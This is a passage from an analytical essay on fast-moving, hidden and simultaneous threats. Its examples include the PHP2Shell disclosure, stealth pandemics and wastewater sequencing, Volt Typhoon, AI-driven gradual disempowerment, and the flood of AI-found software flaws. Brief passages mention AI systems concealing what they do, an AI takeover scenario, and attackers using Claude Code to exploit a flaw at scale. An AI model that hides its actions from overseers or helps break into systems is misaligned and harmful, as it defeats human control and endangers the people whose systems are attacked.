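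Earlier in 2026 the Foundation helped scan PHP with Mythos, but it made the repair its top priority only on 11 August, when OpenAI and the security firm Calif independently reported that the problem could let attackers run their own code on a server. The fixes came out 71 days later, on 21 October.

The team needed much of that time because it does not deliver PHP to most users directly. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) explains that the project publishes source code, which other organisations package for different operating systems and hosting services. These organisations received the fix early under an embargo, an agreement to keep it secret until a set time. Web firewall companies prepared rules to protect sites whose owners would be late to install the fix.

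Details then leaked a day early, according to *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026). The software company Chainguard also published repaired versions more than six hours before the agreed time. Its chief executive said reports of attacks justified this, but Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports did not hold up. Publishing a repair can also help attackers, because a skilled person can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Volker Dusch, who worked on the response for the Foundation, told Barnes that people can now do this much faster.

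Some attackers may have known even earlier. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the fixes. According to figures from the internet company Cloudflare, reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026), its network recorded thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement. The count reached tens of thousands within 45 minutes of the announcement and hundreds of thousands within two hours. A tenfold rise over those 75 minutes would mean the count doubled about every 23 minutes.

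Website operators could not act that quickly. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes them spending the day finding out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had worked. Many shut down services. Finland closed its public government web services and the Dutch cyber agency took down its own site, according to BriefTea's *Websites worldwide go offline after two serious flaws found in PHP*, a summary of a BBC report. Britain's cyber agency advised organisations that couldn't fix the problem to consider going offline. Japanese banks and airlines suspended services, and TechRadar's *Which major websites have been hit by the PHP security crisis?* lists Wikipedia and the Internet Archive among the affected sites.

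The expected wave of break-ins did not follow. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no public reports of widespread exploitation by 26 October. A researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks, but these were on decoy servers he had set up to be easy targets. Two days later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported a more serious case, in which hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls in a campaign across four countries. In November, *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) ran under a headline claiming that the exploit "ravages servers", which is hard to reconcile with the other reports of targeted break-ins and a great many failed attempts.

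### Stopping at machine speed

When attempts double every 23 minutes, people don't have time to meet before acting, but they can decide in advance to let a machine act for them. An automatic circuit breaker stops an activity as soon as a measurement crosses a limit, and people work out afterwards what happened.

Stock markets have used circuit breakers for decades. US exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. During a sudden crash in May 2010, an automatic rule paused trading in one important futures contract for five seconds. Prices steadied and soon recovered.

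Firewalls can do something similar for websites by blocking requests that look like known attacks. *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) reports that the security company CrowdSec turned the leaked details into such a rule and had it running 3 hours and 47 minutes before PHP released its fix. The rule blocked its first request 24 minutes later. The leak therefore helped some defenders too, but only those whose systems could already receive new rules at once.

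A circuit breaker can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. On 4 January 2016, China introduced one that halted stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. As prices approached the limit, investors had a reason to sell before a halt stopped them from doing so. On 7 January the market closed for the day after less than half an hour of trading, and regulators suspended the rule.

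Even a very accurate breaker will produce mostly false alarms if real emergencies are rare. If a breaker checks a network every minute and trips wrongly once in 100,000 checks, it will shut down a healthy network about five times a year. If an attack that needs such a fast response happens once a decade, there will be about 50 false stops for every useful one. A shop might accept going offline for an hour each time, but a hospital that loses access to its patient records might not. Operators can set a higher limit to reduce false alarms, but then the breaker reacts later to a real attack.

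Mistakes in fast defences also spread fast. In December 2025 Cloudflare hurriedly changed its firewall to block attacks on React2Shell, a newly discovered flaw in widely used web software. For about 25 minutes, the change disrupted sites that accounted for more than a quarter of Cloudflare's traffic.

Circuit breakers are most useful where operators can stop an activity without much loss and restart it later, as they often can with trading and web traffic. They are less useful in an epidemic, because nobody can stop human contact for the months it takes to produce a vaccine.

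### Attackers face delays too

Attackers usually have work to do before they can benefit from a flaw. They must write an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw), get it to work on servers with different settings, and then find something valuable to do with the access. The race model can make defenders look hopeless if it assumes that attackers are ready at once.

The PHP attackers seem to have struggled to make the exploit work. In an interview quoted by Constantin, the vice-president of Germany's cyber agency said his staff had expected "a much faster track of the attackers". CrowdSec says no public exploit worked reliably on a standard PHP installation. In the first five days its sensors recorded requests from 1,187 addresses, but half sent only one request, and the known attacks need several. Over the weekend the number of new addresses stayed flat at about 130 a day. The millions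 of attempts Cloudflare reported were therefore a poor measure of harm, which hardly grew.

With React2Shell, by contrast, CrowdSec saw the number of attacking addresses grow 27-fold between the second and sixth day, doubling about every 20 hours. *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (The DFIR Report, April 2026) described one operation that used AI tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code, to help exploit the flaw. The operation scanned millions of targets and broke into more than 900, a success rate of well under one in a thousand. The operator still had to sort through the victims and check the stolen data, but AI helped the operation attack at a scale that would once have taken far more labour.

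Forecasts of mass attacks have a mixed record, and the PHP case added some false alarms. SC Media UK reported that the security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew a statement linking PHP2Shell to an attack on a European government agency. The BBC's technology editor compared the flaws to an unexploded bomb and said she had never seen such a dramatic response to a cyber event that had not happened yet (quoted in Slashdot's *Zoe Kleinman*, 2026). In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether PHP2Shell had been a real emergency or an overreaction.

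The outcome alone cannot settle that, because the response changed it. Whittaker (2026) had expected mass break-ins. In *PHP had a rough week for security*, he credits the outcome partly to months of secret coordination that got fixes to the largest hosting companies first. He attributes the rest to luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit, and warns that the next ones may not be.

Some evidence supports his warning. One security researcher told CNBC that his team had built a working exploit in less than a day, according to Constantin. SC Media UK reported that another firm, Trail of Bits, also had an exploit, which its chief executive said worked against standard configurations. Neither exploit is known to have been made public. If someone had published a reliable exploit on the first day, attackers could have used it while many operators were still checking whether they ran PHP.

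## Threats that stay hidden until they can no longer be stopped

Defenders could count the attacks on PHP as they happened, but some threats can't be detected until it is too late to do much about them. A latent threat is a harm that is already spreading or in place before anyone can see its effects. People who wait for visible damage before responding will start late, however quickly they then act.

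The longer the delay between a threat's spread and the harm it causes, the further it can spread before the harm appears. If infections with a new disease double every *d* days, and people fall ill *L* days after infection, then 2^(*L*/*d*) people have been infected for every person who has fallen ill. With a doubling time of three days, that ratio is about three for a delay of five days, 25 for 14 days, and more than 1,000 for 30 days. With a delay of 90 days, about a billion people could be infected by the time the first one falls ill.

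### A pandemic without patients

*Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023) calls the extreme case a "stealth" pandemic. In this scenario, a virus spreads through the air about as easily as Covid-19, causes a mild cold or no symptoms at first, and reaches most of the world within months. Years later, the first people infected become disabled or die. By then, most of the workers who supply food, water and power also carry the virus.

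HIV is the closest precedent. Without treatment, it typically takes eight to ten years to cause AIDS and death. The virus was spreading by 1959 at the latest, but doctors first reported an unusual cluster of immune failure only in 1981. HIV spread slowly because it doesn't travel through the air. No known pathogen combines HIV's delay and deadliness with the speed of Covid-19. Gopal and colleagues consider it very unlikely that one would arise naturally, and worry more about somebody making one deliberately.

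Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) are unsure whether a virus could spread that fast without anyone showing symptoms. They know of no reason why it couldn't, so their study for the research organisation RAND, *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, includes the scenario as a near-worst case.

The delay that hides such a disease would also give researchers time. If a monitoring system found the virus after two months and serious illness began after three years, they would have almost three years to look for a treatment, even if most people had already caught it. That might be enough, since the first Covid-19 vaccines took less than a year. But HIV had no reliable treatment until 1996, 15 years after the first reports. So late detection is much better than none, but it is safest to find the virus while most people are still uninfected.

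### How early is early enough

Suppose infections double every three days and a monitoring system detects the pathogen when 0.1% of people have caught it. Ten more doublings would multiply that share by 1,024, so at that rate half the population would be infected after 27 days and everyone after about 30. Real epidemics slow down towards the end, but most of the time to respond has passed by then.

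The table gives the number of days between detection and the infection of half the population.

| Share infected at detection | Doubling every 1.6 days | Every 3 days | Every 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 17 | 40 |
| 0.1% | 14 | 27 | 63 |
| 0.01% | 20 | 37 | 86 |

Patel and colleagues use a doubling time of 1.6 days, an estimate for Covid-19 in China after the government lifted its restrictions in December 2022. At that rate, a single infection would spread to half of the United States by day 44. They want an alarm at least a week before that, to leave time to hand out protective equipment. A week is a little over four doublings, so the system would have to detect the virus by the time about 2.4% of people had caught it. They set the requirement at 1% because they aim only for the right order of magnitude.

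Biosecurity planners usually combine detection with protective equipment, buildings that keep germs out, and medicines made at short notice. In a silent pandemic the other three depend heavily on detection, because few people will wear a respirator against a disease they have never heard of. Some defences, such as cleaning the air in offices and shops, can run all the time. Patel and colleagues think this might stop a milder silent disease, but they would not rely on it in the worst cases, because people would still infect each other at close range.

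### Reading everything in a sample

Most medical tests look for a particular germ. One common hospital panel covers 22 respiratory pathogens and would probably miss a new one unless it closely resembled something on the list. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads all the genetic material in a sample. In *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, Grimm explains that a laboratory breaks the DNA and RNA into fragments and reads the sequence of letters in each one. Software then matches these sequences, called reads, to known organisms and sets aside those that match nothing.

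A genetic sequence that is becoming more common in sewage is a more useful warning sign than one that is merely unfamiliar, since sewage is full of microbes that nobody has catalogued. Gopal and colleagues point out that any pathogen able to cause a pandemic has to spread rapidly, so its fragments will turn up more and more often at one monitoring station after another. A system can look for this pattern without anyone having identified the pathogen beforehand.

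The difficulty is that very few of the reads come from any one virus. Patel and colleagues estimate the number of reads needed per day as

*n* = (*o* × *g*) / (*a* × *I* × 2^(−*τ*/*d*) × *m*)

Here *o* is the number of times the same piece of the virus must appear in a day's data before the software flags it (assumed to be 100), and *g* is the length of the virus's genome (30,000 letters). The variable *a* is the share of reads that would come from the virus if everyone sampled had it, and *I* is the share of people infected at detection (1%). The laboratory takes *τ* days to produce a result, and the factor 2^(−*τ*/*d*) accounts for fewer people being infected when the sample was taken. The variable *m* is the number of positions in which a read can contain the whole piece, so it is larger for longer reads.

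Patel and colleagues apply the formula to two kinds of sample. Wastewater from aircraft at ten major international airports covers many people at once, but the virus is very dilute and its fragments are short, so this approach needs about 90 billion short reads a day. Nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers a day contain far more of the virus and give longer reads, so about 515 million are enough. They estimate the cost at roughly $131 million a year for the wastewater and $129 million for the swabs.

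In the study's summary, Patel and colleagues recommend different figures of 145 billion short reads and 16 million long reads a day. The difference matters most for the swabs. One sequencing cartridge reads about 3 million long fragments in 12 hours, so 16 million reads would take six cartridges a day, while 515 million would take 172. The costs above correspond to the larger number. Patel and colleagues describe their results as order-of-magnitude estimates, and the mismatch is a good reason to treat them that way.

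The formula also shows why very early warning is expensive. Finding the virus at a tenth of the prevalence takes ten times as many reads but detects it only 3.3 doublings earlier. That is ten days if infections double every three days, and about five if they double every 1.6 days.

### Results from the field

The Nucleic Acid Observatory, now part of the non-profit SecureBio, has tested how well sequencing detects viruses in real sewage. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues compared sequencing data from earlier studies with local infection rates. When 1% of people caught Covid-19 in a week, the virus made up about four in ten billion sequencing reads in one study and about two in ten million in another. Differences between sewer systems and laboratory methods probably explain much of this gap.

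The cost estimates vary just as widely. Finding a virus like the one that causes Covid-19 at a single site before 1% of people had caught it would cost between $144,000 and $11.8 million a year. Finding it before 0.01% had caught it would cost between about $2 million and more than $1 billion. A laboratory can cut these costs more than twentyfold by first concentrating the viruses on a chosen list, but this may make other viruses harder to find and is of little use against one that nobody expects.

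These results suggest that the RAND estimate for wastewater is optimistic. Patel and colleagues assume that one read in a million comes from the virus when 1% of people are infected. That is about four times the highest share that Grimm and colleagues found, and more than 2,000 times the lowest. Aircraft wastewater may make up some of the difference, because SecureBio (2026) reports preliminary evidence that human viruses account for a much larger fraction of reads in it than in city sewage.

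SecureBio and its partners have detected measles 21 times, including a single case in a sewer system serving more than a million people. They don't yet know how many cases they missed. Measles is also easier to detect than a new virus, because a few sequencing reads are enough to recognise a virus already in the database.

Speed is a bigger weakness. In March 2026 the group reported a measles detection seven days after sampling, its fastest yet. It sees a way to reach five days and, with a lot more money, eventually three. The OpenAI Foundation has given SecureBio a grant for its early-warning work. Patel and colleagues assume a two-day delay for wastewater. If infections double every 1.6 days, a seven-day delay would require almost nine times as much sequencing as a two-day delay to raise the alarm at the same stage.

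The existing programmes are also much smaller than the RAND design. By March, SecureBio and its partners had published 1.3 trillion wastewater reads, about two weeks' worth at the design's rate of 90 billion a day. SecureBio had collected more than 16,000 nasal swabs in Boston, fewer than the design calls for in two days.

Governments have begun to pay for such systems. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* (2026) describes new metagenomic surveillance of patients and wastewater. For the United States, Grimm proposes a federal programme costing up to $100 million a year. The largest part, at $44 million, would swab travellers at 20 airports. In his simulations, this would find a new respiratory pathogen before 0.015% of air travellers had caught it. That would be very early for a disease arriving from abroad, but if the outbreak started inside the country,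 travellers might catch it later than everyone else.

*Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) uses another RAND model to compare continuous environmental sampling with waiting for symptoms and with using wearable sensors to notice changes in people's bodies. Environmental sampling detected the pathogen fastest in the main scenario. Its lead shrank when most infected people had symptoms, which is reassuring for outbreaks in which few people have symptoms, but it also shrank when the disease spread very easily.

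### An alarm that leads to action

In 2013, Israel found poliovirus in sewage from the town of Rahat. The government vaccinated children on a large scale, and the outbreak ended without a case of paralysis. Officials knew what the virus did and already had a vaccine. They would have neither advantage if the alarm were about an unknown virus with no visible victims.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026) describes a false alarm from 2025. A contractor found pieces of the Covid-19 virus next to apparently synthetic material in American city sewage, and could not rule out something malicious. Health officials received the report just before a holiday weekend. It was full of jargon and did not explain how or why the samples were taken. Experts needed several days to establish that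 the material was laboratory contamination.

If a real virus doubled every 1.6 days, an alarm at 1% would leave nine days, and a check like that could take up half of them. Patel and colleagues deliberately leave this problem out by assuming a fast bureaucracy and a cooperative public, so that they can study the equipment separately.

Officials can also overreact to warnings or start ignoring them. BioWatch, an American programme that has sampled city air for biological weapons for two decades, lost the trust of local officials because of its false positives. In 2024, signs of bird flu in sewage led to costly investigations in several places, and the source turned out to be milk processing and the washing of farm vehicles.

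The Center for Health Security recommends that officials decide beforehand which level of concern leads to which action, who has the authority to order it, and how fast. How concerned they should be depends on the place as well as the germ. Anthrax in the sewage of Uvalde, Texas, would be unremarkable because it occurs naturally there. A detection of Nipah virus in Nashville would probably be a laboratory error, so officials would first repeat the test. If the second test confirmed a new and growing sequence, they could look for it in other cities and find some of the carriers. They would then have to decide whether to hand out protective equipment and limit contact between people.

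That last decision would be the hardest, because it would disrupt millions of lives over a disease that had not yet made anyone seriously ill. Gopal and colleagues suggest recruiting in advance respected scientists and doctors who could assess the evidence within days and speak publicly. They expect most such viruses to show obvious signs of deliberate engineering, which would let experts agree quickly. If the signs were ambiguous, the first warning would have to be more tentative, and fewer people would follow it.

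### Intruders who wait

A virus has to spread to cause a pandemic, and its growth makes it detectable. A hacker who has broken into a power company can wait and choose when to begin the damage, and until then there may be no growth to measure.

Volt Typhoon is the best-known example. Microsoft disclosed the campaign in May 2023 and attributed it to hackers backed by the Chinese state, which China denies. In February 2024, American security agencies reported that the group had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The hackers mostly used stolen passwords and the networks' own administrative tools, so their activity looked like routine maintenance. They showed little interest in ordinary spying, and the agencies concluded that they were preparing to disrupt these services in a future crisis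 or war.

Investigators found Volt Typhoon before it caused a blackout, so a hidden threat of this kind can be discovered in time. But the victims often depended on outsiders to tell them. An electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, learned of its intruders from the FBI in November 2023. The security company Dragos later found that they had been in its network for more than 300 days.

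Discovery also did not end the threat. In December 2023 the FBI removed the group's software from hundreds of home and office routers, which the hackers had used to hide where they were connecting from. Many of these routers were too old to receive security updates, and the hackers could infect them again. It is also very hard to prove that a network is clean, because an operator who finds one hidden entrance can't easily tell whether there is another.

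Operators can prepare for an attack without finding the intruder. In December 2015, hackers who had been inside Ukrainian electricity companies for months cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Engineers restored it within hours by going to the substations and operating the switches by hand. This was possible only because the equipment still had manual controls and staff knew how to use them. Hidden access is therefore less threatening when organisations can work without their computers for a while. The same preparation would help against AI systems that conceal what they are doing, at least if those systems act only through computers.

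### Problems that weaken the people dealing with them

Some dangers stay hidden even though everybody can see the individual events that contribute to them. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the decisive path, the catastrophe is a single sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. On the accumulative path, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event it could once have handled causes an irreversible collapse.

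The smaller disruptions include disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and lost jobs, which researchers usually treat as social problems separate from existential risk. Kasirzadeh argues that they can interact. For example, if disinformation destroys trust in the authorities, people may ignore a genuine warning about a cyberattack or an epidemic. Each disruption may look manageable to the people dealing with it, while nobody tracks the combined effect on society's ability to cope.

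*Disempowerment spirals*, an essay on Cotton-Barratt's blog, describes one way such a decline can happen. A disempowerment spiral is a feedback loop in which a threat reduces people's capacity to respond to it. In one example, a criminal gang takes over a city by intimidating witnesses and bribing the police. Each success makes the gang stronger and the city less able to resist. The essay distinguishes the capacities to understand a problem, to act on it and, for groups, to work together. Most spirals do broad damage, so they also leave people more exposed to unrelated threats, much as AIDS patients die of infections that a healthy body would defeat.

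A simple model with invented numbers shows how such a spiral becomes irreversible. Suppose a problem of size *P* grows by 20% a year, and responders remove 30 units of it each year. They can shrink any problem smaller than 150 units, because 20% of 150 is 30. Now suppose that the problem also weakens the responders, so that they remove only 30 − 0.1*P* units. Next year's problem is then

1.2*P* − (30 − 0.1*P*) = 1.3*P* − 30

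The tipping point falls from 150 units to 100. A problem of 90 units shrinks to 87 the next year and keeps shrinking, while one of 110 grows to 113 and keeps growing. Responders still have two-thirds of their full capacity at 100 units. If the problem starts at 110, their capacity takes almost 12 years to reach zero, and for most of that time they might believe they were coping.

In the model, delay also makes the trend much harder to reverse. A single extra effort in the first year would have reversed it by removing a little more than 10 units, but ten years later that effort would have to remove about 138. The essay therefore recommends noticing and containing problems early, and paying less attention to how a catastrophe would end. It suggests that most existential risks involve a spiral of some kind, but acknowledges that it has no tight argument for this.

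Jan Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They try to explain why people might be unable to reverse a slow handover of decisions to AI systems. Companies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems can do most of this work more cheaply, those institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. The effects then reinforce each other. For instance, companies that no longer need many workers can use their wealth to influence the laws that might have protected those workers.

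People could lose influence over the economy without any single AI system rebelling. The usual statistics might even look good, because the economy could be growing quickly at the same time. States that live on oil revenue are a partial parallel. Many are less responsive to their citizens because they don't need their taxes. Norway is an exception, partly because it was a well-established democracy before it found oil.

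### Whether slow harm is easier to correct

The natural reply is that gradual harm gives people many chances to notice it and change course. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in 1985, governments agreed two years later to limit the chemicals responsible, and the layer is now slowly recovering. A society that hands decisions to AI systems over twenty years will hold several elections in that time. Some early experiments will also go badly, perhaps in one city or company, and others can learn from those failures.

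This is a good reason to expect people to stop many slow declines, and *Disempowerment spirals* agrees that they may well recover control early on. But people can correct a problem only before the tipping point, and only if the means of correction still work. The ozone hole did not make governments worse at negotiating, but a flood of convincing disinformation might, as might a handover to AI that left ministries with no one who understood how their own decisions were made.

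Gradual harm also tends to benefit someone. A company profits from replacing its staff with AI in a way that nobody profits from an epidemic, so there will be organised opposition to reversing the change. Each further step may also be reasonable for the organisation that takes it, particularly if its competitors have already taken it.

People can improve their chances by testing whether a change is still reversible before they need to reverse it. A hospital could run for a day without its AI systems, and a government could check whether its officials can still explain and overrule automated decisions. If the hospital's staff can no longer manage the day, that is a warning sign, even if patient care is better than it has ever been.

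## Many attacks at once and the exhaustion of response capacity

A hospital that loses its computers can send urgent patients to the hospital in the next town, unless that hospital has lost its computers too. Most emergency services depend on such help. A town keeps enough fire crews for the fires it usually has and borrows more for a big one, and electricity companies lend each other repair crews after storms. This is much cheaper than preparing every town for the worst emergency it could face. But if many places have an emergency at the same time, they all need help and have none to spare.

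Suppose 20 towns each have a 5% chance in any week of a fire too big for their own brigade, and together they have enough spare crews for four such fires. If the fires are independent, five or more will break out in the same week about once every seven and a half years. If heatwaves instead cause such fires in all 20 towns at once in 5% of weeks, the towns will run out of crews two or three times a year, even though no town has more big fires than before.

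Engineers use the term "correlated failure" for breakdowns that happen together because they share a cause. An attacker can deliberately produce this kind of failure by hitting many targets at once, and AI makes this easier. Aspen Digital describes a recent break-in where the intruder used AI agents to act faster and on a larger scale than any one person could.

### How a backlog grows

If *a* new cases arrive each day and responders can finish only *c*, the number waiting after *t* days is

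*B* = (*a* − *c*) × *t*

Saturation occurs when the rate at which incidents arrive, *a*, is higher than the rate at which responders can deal with them, *c*. The backlog keeps growing for as long as this lasts, with no upper limit.

For example, suppose 150 people a day need treatment for 30 days, and a health service can treat 100 a day. By the end, 1,500 people are waiting, and a new patient waits 15 days. If arrivals then fall to 80 a day, the backlog shrinks by only 20 a day and takes another 75 days to clear, so a one-month surge causes delays for three and a half months. If arrivals fell only to 95 a day, clearing the backlog would take 300 days.

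Over the 105 days, 10,500 patients wait an average of seven and a half days. If the surge lasted 15 days instead of 30, the total waiting time would be a quarter as long, because the backlog and the time needed to clear it would both halve. Stopping a surge early therefore helps more than the number of cases avoided would suggest.

Delay can also make each case worse, which adds to the work of handling it. A patient with an untreated infection gets sicker, and an intruder who stays in a network for two weeks can do more damage than one the staff remove on the first day. If a 15-day wait adds 15% to the work per case, the same staff can treat only about 87 patients a day, and the backlog at first shrinks by seven a day instead of 20. If the wait adds 25%, they can treat only 80 a day, which equals the number of new arrivals. The backlog then never clears, even though the surge is over and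 the staff could easily handle 80 fresh cases a day.

Queues also form when capacity is sufficient on average, because cases arrive irregularly. In the simplest textbook model, with one responder and random arrivals, the average wait is four times the length of an average case when the responder is busy 80% of the time, and 19 times when the responder is busy 95% of the time. A service that looks efficient because its staff are always busy may have little room for even a small surge.

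### Hospitals during Covid-19

In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals could use spare capacity elsewhere because the virus reached places at different times. In spring 2020, German hospitals still had empty beds and took in intensive care patients from Italy and France. Later waves often filled hospitals across whole countries at once.

French, Hulse and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Hospital Strain on Excess Deaths During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, estimated how the share of American intensive care beds in use was related to excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected for the time of year. They used data from July 2020 to July 2021, and their statistical model allowed for differences between states. If 75% of intensive care beds nationwide were in use, the model predicted 12,000 excess deaths two weeks later (95% confidence interval about 8,600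 to 17,300). Above 100% of capacity, it predicted 80,000 (about 54,000 to 133,000), nearly seven times as many.

Overload did not cause all of these deaths. A bigger wave of Covid-19 fills more beds and kills more people, even in hospitals with plenty of staff. French and colleagues describe bed use as a marker of wider problems, including cancelled services and people's reluctance to seek care. In spring 2020, for example, visits to American emergency departments fell by 23% for heart attacks and 20% for strokes.

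Comparing Covid-19 patients with each other removes part of this problem. *Association of Intensive Care Unit Patient Load and Demand With Mortality Rates* followed 8,516 of them in 88 American veterans' hospitals. Those treated in intensive care when demand peaked had nearly twice the risk of death of those treated when it was low. Full units may admit only the sickest patients, which would raise the death rate even if care were just as good. But *Hospital segregation, critical care strain, and inpatient mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* adjusted for age, other illnesses and severity in New York City, and still found more deaths under strain, both in intensive care and outside it. Overload itself therefore likely killed people, though probably fewer than the 80,000 might suggest.

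Forecasts of overload can also turn out wrong because people act on the danger. In December 2020, *Construction of a demand and capacity model for intensive care* estimated that, under pessimistic assumptions, a shortage of beds in England could cause about 49,000 to 104,000 extra deaths by the end of April. Demand apparently never exceeded capacity nationally. England went into lockdown in early January, which reduced new patients when hospitals could not have added beds fast enough.

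### A single faulty update

On 19 July 2024, the American company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running its security software. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but by then about 8.5 million Windows machines had crashed, according to Microsoft. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the disruption was widespread because many of the crashed machines belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres.

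Many of the computers crashed again whenever they restarted, so staff had to go to each one and delete a file by hand. If that took 15 minutes per machine, repairing all 8.5 million would take about 270,000 working days. An outside firm could usually send extra technicians to a customer in trouble, but that day its other customers needed them too.

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while most of its competitors recovered sooner. This was partly because Delta's system for assigning crews to flights could not process so many changes at once, so the backlog lasted longer than the fault that had caused it.

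The failure was still recoverable. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of the affected software was running again within ten days. The fault had not destroyed data, everyone soon knew the cause, and nobody was trying to obstruct the repairs. An attacker who controlled the same update channel could have done far more damage.

### More software flaws than people can fix

AI has greatly increased the number of software flaws people find. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published flaws by 13 November 2026, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025. According to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026), Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in its October update alone, compared with 1,261 in all of 2020, its previous record year.

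These totals exaggerate the danger. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of published flaws, and KIberblick reports that this share has stayed stable. Only one of the flaws in Microsoft's October update was already known to be under attack. Wilson (2026), in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*, warns that counting fixes is misleading because some flaws are much easier to exploit than others. Companies also install Microsoft's fixes as a bundle, so they don't have to handle 1,400 fixes separately.

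But even if the share of published flaws that attackers exploit stays at 1.4%, the number exploited grows as more flaws are published. At that rate, attackers exploited about 670 of the flaws published in 2025 and will exploit about 1,400 of those published by mid-November 2026. Google's narrower count also rose, from 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026 (Greig 2026, *Google*).

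The backlog is easiest to see in open-source software, where maintainers often work in small teams and many are unpaid. Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos. Under the same programme, Anthropic also searches open-source projects for flaws and reports them. A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) gave these figures for 2 November.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
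|---|---|
| AI models found a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported it to the maintainers | 5,087 |
| The maintainers responded | 3,635 |
| The maintainers released a fix | 629 |

The stages are not a strict sequence, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without the outside review. It says that human review is the step that limits its pace, and that it has not yet reported some confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity.

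Critics of the project count 217 fixes rather than 629. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) summarizes a review by VulnCheck, which found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 that maintainers had received. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the 217 are only the flaws with the status "fixed" in the ledger, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair. Maintainers had therefore fixed 4% or 12% of the flaws they had received, depending on the count. Neither count includes repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco made to their own products.

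Maintainers made 629 fixes in about seven months. At that rate, they would need roughly four years to deal with the other 4,458 reports, even if no more arrived. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since many reports were only a few weeks old and some will turn out to be wrong. But new findings keep arriving, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 11,813 between 8 September and 2 November. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but its figures match Anthropic's.

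Reports of security flaws take up maintainers' time even when they are wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, analysed 34 of the reports he received from Anthropic. Of these, 19 did not describe real security flaws, and he had confirmed six as low severity, according to Poireault. Aspen Digital reports that several maintainers of other projects asked Anthropic to slow down. It also reports that the median time to resolve flaws on the US government's list of actively exploited flaws rose from 32 to 43 days. The volume of less important work may be part of the reason.

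Delay in fixing flaws is also riskier than it used to be. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that if one AI model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. From January 2027, Anthropic will therefore give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it makes a serious flaw public. The shorter deadline makes sense if attackers would soon find the flaw anyway, but it doesn't give maintainers more hours to work on repairs. Anthropic tries to compensate by suggesting fixes where it can and by agreeing on a pace with maintainers before it sends a project many reports.

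### Several pandemics at once

The biologist Kevin Esvelt, who co-founded SecureBio, describes a much worse case of saturation in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022). He warns that if scientists published a list of viruses able to cause pandemics, one skilled person could start several pandemics at once. Even the harshest lockdowns might struggle to contain so many outbreaks. Vaccines would take months at best, and most countries lack enough protective equipment for the workers who keep food, water and power flowing. Societies would collapse if those workers could not or would not do their jobs.

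Several simultaneous pandemics would strain the same laboratories, factories and hospital staff. If the world's factories needed a year to make enough vaccine against one disease, they would need three years for three. Immunity to one virus might give no protection against the others, so people who had recovered from one disease could fall ill with the next. Countries also could not count on sending patients or nurses abroad, because the outbreaks would have begun in many places at once.

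However, some measures work against several diseases at once. Closing a school or cleaning the air in an office slows three airborne viruses as well as it slows one. Esvelt recommends equipment and buildings that protect people from many pathogens, along with restrictions on research that would identify dangerous viruses. Each additional disease requires much less extra work with general measures like these than with vaccines and treatments.

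Esvelt does not think this catastrophe is especially likely. He wrote in 2022 that nobody had publicly identified a credible virus of this kind, and he expects that attackers would also reach a limit on how many they could prepare. AI could loosen both limits if it made the research easier.

### Ways to keep up

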